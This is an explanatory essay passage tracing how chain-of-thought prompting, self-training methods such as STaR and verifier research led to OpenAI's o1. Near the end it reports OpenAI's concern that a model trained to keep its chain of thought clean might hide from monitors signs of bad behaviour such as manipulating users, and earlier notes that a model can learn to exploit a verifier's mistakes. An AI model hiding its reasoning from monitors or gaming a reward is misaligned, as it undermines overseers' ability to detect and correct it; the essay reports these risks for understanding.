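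The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. The researchers also tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions themselves and found the same pattern. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

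To find out why, they had models turn problems into short computer programs and then get the answers from those programs in different ways. The program helped little if the model had to answer immediately. Working through it in written steps helped much more, and running it on a computer usually helped more still. The main benefit of written steps therefore seems to be more reliable calculation, which ordinary software does better.

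The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, and its advice to use chain-of-thought prompts selectively has held up better than its exact figures. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons in November 2026 and found that 16, including this one, had done nothing to stop the model from writing out steps when it was supposed to answer directly. Sprague and colleagues had checked that the direct answers came early in the replies, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Any steps in the direct answers would make the measured gains from chain-of-thought prompting too small, especially in maths, where models are most likely to write them.

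Ariel and colleagues found the same weakness in the idea that stronger models need written steps less. On competition maths, when models were free to write steps in their "direct" answers, the gain from a chain of thought hardly rose with a model's ability. When the researchers cut direct answers short, the gain was about one point larger for each extra point of accuracy a model had without steps. On questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, however, the typical gain was only 0.7 points, which supports the original finding about tasks outside maths and logic.

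### Use in laboratories' models

Google was the first laboratory to build on this work, starting with Minerva in June 2022. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) created Minerva by training PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They tested it with the eight examples from Google's January paper and with majority voting, and cited the sources of both.

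On the MATH competition problems, PaLM scored 8.8%, Minerva 33.6%, and Minerva with voting 50.3%. The best published score had been 6.9%, from the version of GPT-2 that did worse when it wrote out solutions. On GSM8K, an easier test, the further training added only about two points to PaLM's score, while voting added almost twenty and brought it to 78.5%. Voting, a published prompting method, therefore contributed more than the new training data on GSM8K and somewhat less on MATH.

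Minerva still depended on examples in the prompt to set the format. Flan-PaLM, which Google released later in 2022, was fine-tuned on data that included chains of thought. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), the data covered 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets. Google Research's *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* explains that only some of the training examples included a chain of thought, and that fine-tuning took 0.2% of the computing power used to train PaLM originally. Chung et al. (2024), in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, report that Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by 9.4% on average, although that figure reflects all the tasks, not just the chains of thought.

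Flan-PaLM is the clearest early case of a laboratory training a general-purpose model to write chains of thought, less than a year after the January paper. It learned by copying worked solutions, while later reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning.

Outside Google, the best evidence of influence is how laboratories tested their models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K with five chain-of-thought examples, and cites earlier work for the method. It compares this with Minerva's score of 58.8% without voting. OpenAI had also included part of GSM8K's training set of worked solutions in GPT-4's original training data, so GPT-4 had seen such solutions before anyone prompted it. This is little evidence of Google's influence, because GSM8K was OpenAI's own dataset.

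Google used a refined form of majority voting to report an MMLU score for Gemini Ultra, a model it described in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the model wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. Google took the majority answer if enough of them agreed, and otherwise used the model's single most likely reply. This raised the score from 84.0% to 90.0%. Plain majority voting raised it only to 85.0%, which fits the finding that chains of thought add little on questions of knowledge.

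These reports show that the labs knew of the prompting methods and used them, at least for measurement. A citation is weaker evidence that a lab depended on a paper, since researchers routinely cite work they could have done without. There is no comparable evidence that the theorems changed how any lab trained a model.

### Who wrote the papers

The table shows how many people from each employer or university wrote the main follow-up papers, based on the affiliations listed in each paper. Anyone who wrote several papers is counted once for each.

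| Work | Authors | At Google | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Least-to-most prompting | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| ReAct | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Feng and colleagues | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| *To CoT or not to CoT?* | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Google accounts for 28 of the 33 authors on the four prompting papers, but only 1 of the 22 on the other four. ReAct's lead author, Shunyu Yao, was a student at Princeton, but even that paper came out of an internship at Google. Most of the follow-up work that laboratories visibly used therefore came from laboratories themselves, which released it through academic channels.

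People also moved between institutions. Jason Wei, lead author of the chain-of-thought paper and a co-author of the papers on self-consistency and least-to-most prompting, left Google for OpenAI in early 2023 and later worked on o1. Yao joined OpenAI in 2024, probably too late to have much effect on o1, which came out that September. Others worked on Google's Gemini, whose author list, reproduced in *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), includes Xuezhi Wang, who led the work on self-consistency, and Shane Gu, a co-author of the "Let's think step by step" paper.

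A researcher who changes laboratories, as Wei did, can bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Such moves are also partly a result of publication, because rival laboratories can use a well-known paper to identify people to hire.

### Would the laboratories have done it anyway?

Google almost certainly would have continued this work even if it had kept its prompting research to itself. Wei and Wang had both worked on the January paper, and their voting paper followed about two months later, too soon for outside reactions to have contributed much. They also had PaLM, which outsiders couldn't use. Minerva's developers could still have learned about the prompting research from colleagues, and one of them, Anders Andreassen, had co-written the scratchpad paper.

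OpenAI is harder to judge. Its verifier system already generated a hundred solutions per problem, and Cobbe and colleagues had taken votes among those the verifier ranked highest. Dropping the verifier and taking the vote among all the solutions would have been a small change, so OpenAI would probably have tried it before long. The year before ReAct, OpenAI had also built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. WebGPT lacked ReAct's written thoughts, but adding them would not have been a large step once chain-of-thought prompting was known.

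Still, publication saved OpenAI some work. Google's researchers tested their methods on OpenAI's models as well as their own, because anyone could pay to use OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues reported that voting across several attempts raised the score of one of these models, code-davinci-002, from 60.1% to 78.0% on GSM8K. OpenAI could learn from a competitor's paper how much voting improved its own model, as well as the prompts and number of attempts used.

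Even if Google had published none of this, the ideas could have reached OpenAI through Wei's move there, about a year after the January paper. Confidentiality agreements might have prevented Wei from sharing some of them, and without the paper OpenAI might not have known to hire Wei. But staff changed labs often enough that Google could not have counted on keeping a simple prompting technique secret for long.

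## Training models on their own reasoning, 2022 to 2024

Training a model to write out its steps requires worked solutions, which are expensive to collect from people. In March 2022, two months after Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published *STaR*, which had the model write the solutions itself. The model started with about ten worked examples and generated thousands.

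### The STaR algorithm

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", needs a base model, a few solved examples for the prompt, and a large set of problems with known answers but no worked solutions. Each round has five steps.

1. The model attempts every problem with the solved examples in its prompt, so it writes a chain of thought and then an answer.
2. A program compares the answers with the known ones and keeps the chains that led to correct answers.
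3. Where the model failed, the program puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and the model tries again. If the new chain reaches the right answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original base model on all the chains kept.
5. The fine-tuned model makes the attempts in the next round.

Giving the model the correct answer as a hint lets it work backwards to a plausible solution, so it can train on more than the problems it could already solve. The training loop repeats until accuracy levels off.

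Here is how one round might go with three invented problems.

| Problem and correct answer | First attempt | Attempt with the hint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baker fills 3 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. How many are left? (14) | 3 × 8 = 24, and 24 − 10 = 14 | Not needed | Keep the first attempt |
| Tickets cost $12 for adults and half that for children. What do 2 adults and 3 children pay? ($42) | 2 + 3 = 5 people, and 5 × 12 = $60 | 2 × 12 = 24, 3 × 6 = 18, and 24 + 18 = $42 | Keep the second attempt |
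| A full 50-litre tank leaks 4 litres an hour for 6 hours. Someone then adds 5 litres. How much is in it? (31) | 50 − 4 = 46, and 46 + 5 = 51 | 50 − 6 = 44, and 44 + 5 = 49 | Discard both |

The model then trains on its solutions to the roll and ticket problems as if it had solved both unaided. The tank problem adds nothing to the training data this round. But the ticket solution multiplies a price by a number of people, and a model that learns this pattern may multiply 4 litres by 6 hours in the next round.

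### Why this is close to reinforcement learning

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward R of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For a problem x, the model produces a chain of reasoning r and an answer y with probability p(r, y | x). Its expected reward J is the sum of p(r, y | x) · R(y) over all possible chains and answers, which equals its chance of answering correctly.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, called the gradient and written ∇J. The reward rule doesn't depend on the parameters, and calculus gives ∇p = p · ∇log p, so

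∇J = Σ p(r, y | x) · R(y) · ∇log p(r, y | x).

The last factor, ∇log p, is the direction that makes one particular chain and answer more likely, and ordinary fine-tuning on that text moves the parameters the same way. One can estimate the sum by generating some attempts and averaging R · ∇log p over them. Because R is 0 for wrong attempts and 1 for correct ones, this is almost the same as discarding the wrong attempts and fine-tuning on the rest.

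STaR departs from this formula in several ways. It uses only the model's most likely attempt at each problem, and it trains for many steps on one batch of attempts, even though each step changes the model that generated them. The hinted chains also come from a model that was given the answer.

### What STaR achieved

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives its percentage of correct answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and on GSM8K.

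| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a direct answer | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on bare answers | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J came close to the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model thirty times its size that was trained on answers without reasoning. The method also taught GPT-J to add numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, but after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums of all lengths right.

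The GSM8K result was much weaker. After more than 36 rounds, GPT-J still solved only about 10% of the problems, while OpenAI had reached 20.6% with a model of the same size by training it on human solutions. GPT-J trained on only 28.7% of the GSM8K problems because it never solved the others, and the hints supplied just 0.5%. GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic.

### Rewarding answers or steps

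STaR keeps any chain of reasoning that ends in a correct answer, even if the reasoning is bad. In an example from DeepMind, then Google's sister laboratory, a model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled 6 to get the correct answer, 12.

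In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared two ways of training a model on GSM8K. Outcome supervision uses feedback on only the final answer, while process supervision uses feedback on each step or demonstrations of it. They used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and had it write 96 solutions to each test problem.

They chose among these solutions by majority vote or with one of two verifiers. The outcome verifier followed OpenAI's 2021 design and learned from whether final answers were correct. The step verifier learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

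| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers (%) | Correct answers with a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, five examples in the prompt | Vote | 41.5 | Not measured |
| STaR without hints | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| STaR without hints | Outcome verifier | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step verifier | 14.1 | 3.5 |
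| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the outcome verifier | Outcome verifier | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the step verifier | Step verifier | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as training on human solutions. It required one to four tokens of human input per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But more of the correct answers came from solutions with faulty steps. The small differences in the last column mean little, since each figure comes from 200 problems and the raters often disagreed.

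The outcome verifier's scores agreed with human verdicts on individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can compute the final answer internally. They warned that the agreement with human verdicts might not hold outside maths, where bad reasoning is more likely to reach a result that scores well.

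OpenAI ran a much larger comparison on the harder MATH competition problems and published it in May 2023 as *Let's Verify Step by Step*. GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people marked each step as good or bad. OpenAI released 800,000 of these labels, about eighty times as many as DeepMind had collected. In a talk that July, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) reported the following scores on a representative sample of the test problems.

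| Choice among GPT-4's solutions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6 |
| Outcome verifier | 72.4 |
| Step verifier | 78 |

On GSM8K the two verifiers had scored almost the same, but here the step verifier led by nearly six points. Longer problems probably explain part of the gap, since a verdict on a whole solution doesn't show where it went wrong. The number of labels probably matters too. The OpenAI team also repeated the comparison on smaller models, using the large step verifier in place of human labellers. The outcome verifier improved when they stopped training it on solutions that reached the right answer by luck, but it still scored below the step verifier.

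OpenAI used the step verifier only to choose among solutions. According to Lightman, it was still an open question how to train a model to write better ones. He found it puzzling that GPT-4 could learn to recognise wrong steps yet kept writing them. The labels were also expensive, because OpenAI had hired doctoral students in maths and physics to produce them, and harder problems would require rarer experts.

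### Larger models and ordinary text

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried a simpler version of STaR on much larger models. Their method, ReST-EM, replaces STaR's hints with many attempts at each problem, 32 for MATH and 64 for programming exercises. A program checks the answers or runs the code against tests and keeps up to ten correct solutions per problem. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on these solutions and repeat the process.

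ReST-EM raised the MATH score of PaLM 2-L, the largest model tested, by 6.3 points to 41.9%. Most of the gain came in the first round. On programming, a second round made test results worse even as the model kept improving on its training problems, probably because it was memorising them. Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human ones, even when both sets had one solution per problem.

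STaR advised against sampling varied attempts because they led GPT-J to reach more right answers through wrong reasoning. Singh and colleagues saw this problem with hints rather than with varied attempts, probably because PaLM 2 solved enough problems properly for varied attempts to be useful, whereas GPT-J reached right answers mostly by luck.

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B on ordinary web text instead of problem sets. The model wrote a short "thought" after every token, and a thought was rewarded if it made the words that followed easier to predict than the model's other thoughts at that point did. Without any training on the test tasks, the model improved its accuracy from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Longer thoughts helped more, but writing one at every token takes a great deal of compute.

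### What the methods owed to earlier papers

If Google's chain-of-thought paper helped bring about reasoning models, the first attempts to train them should show its influence. The table shows what each project took from prompting research and what it took from OpenAI's 2021 work on verifiers.

| Work | From prompting research | From OpenAI's verifier research |
|---|---|---|
| STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues | Ten CommonsenseQA examples from Google's January 2022 paper, slightly edited, and the scratchpad format for sums | GSM8K problems, but no verifier |
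| Uesato and colleagues | Prompts with worked examples, majority voting, and STaR | The outcome verifier and many of its settings |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step*, presented by Lightman | Solutions written in steps, and majority voting as a comparison | The method of scoring many solutions and choosing the best |
| ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues | Prompts with step-by-step solutions, and early experiments on Minerva | GSM8K as a test, but no verifier |
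| Quiet-STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues | STaR's training loop | GSM8K as a test, but no verifier |

STaR, ReST-EM and Quiet-STaR therefore grew out of prompting research, while the DeepMind and OpenAI comparisons drew on both lines.

STaR has the most direct link to the January paper, because GPT-J generated its first training examples on CommonsenseQA from Google's prompt. But Zelikman and colleagues could easily have written ten everyday examples themselves, and for arithmetic they used scratchpads. They took the idea of the training loop from expert iteration, a 2017 method in which a game-playing program learns from its own best moves. STaR also appeared only two months after the January paper, so some of the work may have begun before it.

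The January paper is less directly linked to ReST-EM. Singh and colleagues don't cite the January paper, but some of them had first noticed the value of model-written solutions while working with Minerva, which Google had tested with that paper's examples. This work all took place at Google and its sister laboratory, where the technique could have spread without publication.

OpenAI matters most here because it released the first widely used reasoning model. In his talk, Lightman presented verifiers and chain of thought as separate lines of earlier work and cited the benefit of step-by-step reasoning as one motivation for the project. This is first-hand evidence that OpenAI's researchers had learned from the prompting papers, but it doesn't show that they needed them, because OpenAI had been training models on step-by-step solutions since 2021. Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, who led the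 2021 verifier paper, were also among Lightman's co-authors.

OpenAI may have learned of DeepMind's comparison from researchers who moved there from DeepMind, as well as from the published paper. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, a 2026 essay on the history of these methods, notes that the researchers who made the comparison later described it as work done at DeepMind by people "now at OpenAI".

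### Why the gains were modest

Recent accounts mostly attribute the timing to the base models. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become viable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards. The slides for an accompanying lecture, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, also cite more stable training and the unambiguous rewards offered by maths and code.

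The 2022 results depended heavily on the base model. With worked examples in its prompt and one attempt per problem, GPT-J solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems, while DeepMind's model solved 45.7%. At those rates, a first pass through the training problems would give GPT-J about 230 correct chains to learn from and DeepMind's model more than 3,000. STaR-style training then raised the DeepMind model's score to 63.6%. Given a strong enough model, the method therefore worked on grade-school maths two years before o1.

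Harder problems need a stronger model because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves a twenty-step problem about once in 1,250 attempts, compared with once in eight at 90%. A moderate improvement in the base model can therefore make correct solutions frequent enough to train on.

Many researchers concluded that the reward was the problem. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warned that a model rewarded only for final answers could fall into "aimless exploration". Step verifiers could give more frequent feedback, and experiments seemed to favour learned verifiers. In DeepMind's tests without human solutions, models trained against the outcome verifier got 31.5% of single answers wrong, compared with 36.4% for models trained directly on correct answers.

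But a verifier is itself a model, and another model can learn to exploit its mistakes. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) describes using step verifiers as the main reward as risky. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts them with programs that check an answer and leave much less to exploit. After later successes with final-answer rewards, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) suggests that the advantage of judging each step may be less fundamental than researchers had thought. DeepMind's 2022 finding of a near-tie between STaR and human solutions was an early hint of this.

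Computing power limited the early methods too. Zelikman and colleagues capped the length of STaR's training rounds to save computation. Singh and colleagues worked in a few large rounds because training continuously on fresh attempts took too much computation for big models. Lambert writes that in modern training, a model makes new attempts at the same problems hundreds or even thousands of times. He adds that some earlier methods improved a model's maths or coding but weakened its other abilities.

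The chains in these experiments were also short. STaR's model imitated brief examples, and when its solutions differed in length from human ones, they usually had fewer steps. A model trained this way had little chance to learn to check its work or start again. Much longer chains require a base model that can handle long texts.

These obstacles may have mattered more to the timing of reasoning models than Google's January 2022 paper did. But weak base models are unlikely to fully explain the timing. By May 2023, majority voting among GPT-4's solutions got about 70% of the sampled competition problems right, so OpenAI already had a model that could supply plenty of correct chains sixteen months before it released o1.

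## OpenAI's o1: a method kept secret

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of the first widely used reasoning model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported many test scores but described the training in only a few sentences. That was too little for anyone outside OpenAI to reproduce o1, whereas Google's prompting papers had included their prompts for anyone to try.

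### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its chain of thought productively. In training, the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one wasn't working. OpenAI also called the process highly data-efficient.

Two plots showed o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition for American high-school students. Accuracy rose both as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning and as the trained model spent longer on each answer. Both plots used a logarithmic scale for compute, so each equal step along the axis multiplied the compute by the same amount. If ten times the compute raised accuracy by 15 points, the next 15 points would take a hundred times the original amount.

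The table compares the new models with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of human competitors the model would have beaten.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
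| MATH, competition problems | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 11 | 62 | 89 |

On GPQA Diamond, o1 was the first model to beat the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited for comparison. OpenAI no longer included GSM8K among the main results because the leading models all did too well on it. Human judges preferred o1-preview's replies to GPT-4o's on maths and programming, but not on some writing tasks.

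OpenAI also used two of the older techniques to get these results. The vote among 64 attempts is the method Google's researchers had published in March 2022. For o1's best AIME score, 93%, OpenAI had the model write 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with a "learned scoring function", much as it had used a verifier to rank solutions to GSM8K problems in 2021.

### What OpenAI left out

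OpenAI did not disclose its reinforcement learning algorithm, how it rewarded the model's attempts, which problems it trained the model on or how much compute the points on the plots represented. It published o1-preview's chain of thought for a few sample problems, but otherwise users saw only a summary.

In one of the samples, o1-preview had to decode a string of letters, given another coded string and its meaning, "Think step by step". The model counted letters and tried anagrams and simple substitutions before it worked out that each pair of coded letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. O and Y are the 15th and 25th letters, so together they stand for the 20th, T. The hidden message was that there are three Rs in "strawberry", a fact language models were notorious for getting wrong.

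OpenAI's researchers disclosed a little more in public talks. Three weeks after the release, El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024) took questions from an online audience in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, a talk with the same title as the announcement. When asked whether new training data could explain the improvement, Parascandolo replied that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm. Ren said that for o1-mini, a cheaper model, OpenAI had given reasoning data extra weight in the initial training and then applied the same reinforcement learning.

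The reward took longer to become public. In *Learning Powerful Models*, another OpenAI talk, Kaiser (2025) explained that the company starts with a pretrained model such as GPT-4 and gives it problems, mostly in maths and coding, whose answers a program can check. Training then reinforces the attempts that produce correct answers. By the time of the talk in October 2025, this was no longer much of a secret, since competitors had published their own methods.

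### The researchers' accounts

Kaiser traces reasoning models back to GSM8K. At some point between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the team plotted scores on the test against model size. The best models reached about 35%, and the curve suggested that 60% would take hundreds of trillions of parameters, more than all the text on the internet could train. So the team looked for a way to make a model more powerful without adding layers. Cobbe and colleagues, including Kaiser, had published a similar extrapolation in 2021. Kaiser's talk was about how machines can learn from less data, and he may have tidied the history to fit that theme, but the 2021 paper confirms that OpenAI was worried about this problem early on.

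Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning, and in the 2024 talk he showed slides from one of his first research meetings there. One slide had a problem in which a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave the total weight as 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think about the problem, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and correctly answered 322.

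Another slide had a question about how many musical instruments a person has if they own a clarinet, a piano and a dog. GPT-3 often answered one. When told to think first, it wrote that a piano is not an instrument and still answered one. It answered two only when Parascandolo also told it to break the problem down step by step. He had also plotted the effect, and recalled that adding an instruction such as "think step by step" or "first show your work" greatly raised accuracy on maths problems.

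If the dates are right, someone at OpenAI had found and roughly measured the effect of "Let's think step by step" before Kojima and colleagues published it in May 2022, and probably before Google's paper that January. Parascandolo also saw that prompting produced short, unreliable chains of thought, and that there was little text to learn better ones from, because people seldom write down their inner monologue. He described reinforcement learning as the solution many people had been hoping for.

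Noam Brown, who later worked on o1, had built poker programs that played far better when they could think before acting, an improvement he compares to making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. In a 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown recalled a meal in late 2021 with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. Brown said that language models would need a general way of reasoning and that finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed about the need but thought finding one might not be so hard. Brown learned only later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning for this purpose. The interviewers mentioned a rumour that the project was called "GPT-Zero", which Brown did not confirm.

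Hunter Lightman spent most of the next two and a half years trying to improve OpenAI's models at maths. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from soon after o1's release, he said the team had built several special-purpose systems before a model trained with the new method outscored them all. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, step back and try another approach. Lightman had waited a long time to see this and had doubted that a model trained to predict the next token would ever do it.

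Brown and others had discussed how to build in this kind of backtracking. Eventually they tried simply letting the model think for longer, as a baseline for comparison, and it backtracked and corrected itself without anyone having designed it to. Lightman joked that Brown kept suggesting more thinking time and that it kept working.

Accounts differ on how sudden the progress was. Lightman remembers a moment that changed his mind, whereas Parascandolo said there was no such day and that the models improved gradually. According to Latent Space, Brown also called the progress gradual, but he became convinced around October or November 2023 that it would be a big deal. Not all his colleagues were convinced. Many had thought of reinforcement learning as a way to get more out of limited data, and a large investment in reasoning would take scarce compute away from other projects.

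Brown says it worked when it did partly because the base model was good enough. He thinks the same training would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2. Faster models also made experiments quicker. But he gives much of the credit to OpenAI's decision to invest heavily once it had promising results, not just to better base models, and he thinks reasoning models could have come earlier. Brown has an obvious interest in praising his employer's judgement, but GPT-4's results on competition maths in May 2023 support his view.

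### Q* and Strawberry

The public first heard about this work through leaks. In November 2023, the week OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported on a project called Q*, pronounced "Q star". Anonymous sources said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity.

Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* noted that a source for The Verge denied the board had received such a letter. Later reporting did not link Altman's firing to Q* either, according to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project*. The Decoder reported that Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" and refused to discuss it. His wording comes close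 to confirming that there was something to leak.

One source told Reuters that Q* could do maths at the level of a grade-school pupil, given vast computing resources. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K earlier that year, so this alone would not have been a breakthrough. The excitement would make more sense if a much weaker model had done it, or if its scores were still rising with more training, but OpenAI has never said whether either was true. The timing matches Brown's account of when he became convinced.

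In July 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and kept how it worked secret even from most of its staff. Reuters' sources described a special kind of training that follows a model's initial training. One compared it to STaR, the 2022 method in which a model learns from its own successful solutions. In *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business*, Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati also identified Strawberry with Q* and correctly reported that OpenAI hoped to launch it that autumn.

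Brown and Lightman have confirmed the name Strawberry on the record. Lightman says somebody in the room was eating strawberries when the project needed a name. The evidence for a connection with Q* comes mostly from anonymous sources and journalists. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* says Jerry Tworek, who has since left OpenAI, worked on the approach under all three names. There is no good reason to doubt the connection, but what Q* could do in 2023 is still unknown. Tworek, like Kaiser, co-authored the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K.

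### Did OpenAI need the 2022 papers?

Google's influence on OpenAI is easiest to see in OpenAI's vocabulary. The announcement uses "chain of thought", the name from Google's January 2022 paper, and the code-breaking puzzle contains the instruction that Kojima and colleagues made famous. Kaiser explained reasoning models with a problem about Roger and his five balls, from the best-known figure in the Google paper. Brown's slides for a Stanford course, *RL for LLMs* (2026), cite Wei and colleagues and then the majority voting in Google's Minerva before turning to o1.

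None of this shows that OpenAI learned the technique from Google. People often adopt a rival's name for something they already have, and slides for students present ideas in the order that is easiest to follow. The announcement credits no earlier paper for the method. The comparison with STaR is also weak evidence, because it comes from one anonymous source and a resemblance doesn't show where an idea came from. Reuters noted that Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor who helped create STaR, was not familiar with Strawberry.

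Jason Wei's move from Google to OpenAI is better evidence, because it came before the results that convinced Brown. The public record doesn't show what Wei contributed to o1 or how much of it went beyond what he had already published.

Other evidence also suggests that OpenAI had its own route. By the end of 2021, besides GSM8K and a verifier, it had Parascandolo's prompting experiments and, according to Brown, people working on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The learned scoring function in o1's results suggests that the verifier research continued until the release. Brown wanted models to think longer because of poker and Go, where programs had done so for years before anyone prompted a language model to write out its steps.

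Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI employees describing their own and their colleagues' work after o1 had succeeded. Only OpenAI can check the date on Parascandolo's slides. But several people have given compatible accounts, and the GSM8K paper was published before Google's paper.

OpenAI would most likely have trained models by reinforcement learning on written steps even if Google had published nothing. Google's papers may have saved OpenAI some measurements and internal arguments, and they led it to a useful hire. But getting the training to work took until late 2023, and the papers, which were about prompting, helped little with that.

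Parascandolo's slides also show that it can make little difference whether one laboratory publishes a simple trick. OpenAI did not publish his result, but Kojima and colleagues found the same effect within about a year.

### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

OpenAI said it decided to show users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought after considering user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain for signs of bad behaviour, such as manipulating the user.

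Monitoring was one of OpenAI's reasons for hiding the chain of thought. OpenAI argued that the chain is useful for monitoring only if the model can write freely. A model trained to keep its chain polite and within the rules might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. But an untrained chain may contain things that OpenAI would not want to show the public, so the company hides it. This supports hiding the chain from users, but it would not prevent OpenAI from showing it to outside researchers. OpenAI also wrote that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, but it did not explain how it had done this while leaving the chain unaltered.

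OpenAI said less about competition, but the competitive reason for hiding o1's chains is easy to infer. Worked solutions are expensive to collect, and ones that include false starts and corrections are especially rare. A competitor with enough of o1's chains could fine-tune its own model on them and skip much of the reinforcement learning. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Brown compared hiding the chains to keeping a leading model's parameters private and said the decision had not been contentious inside the company.

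Developers were less happy. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI charged them for the tokens in the hidden chain but did not let them see those tokens.

Hiding the chain has since become common practice, and by 2026 it involved encryption. Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic do it. Users of chat products such as ChatGPT see a summary. Developers who connect their own software to a model get an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning, which they can store but can't read.

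The company sends developers an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they can't read, because its servers don't always keep a record of the conversation, sometimes at the customer's request. Suppose a programming assistant asks to run a test, and the developer's computer runs it. The model needs its earlier reasoning to carry on from there, so the developer's software returns the encrypted copy along with the test result, and the company's server decrypts it.

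### What competitors could learn from the announcement

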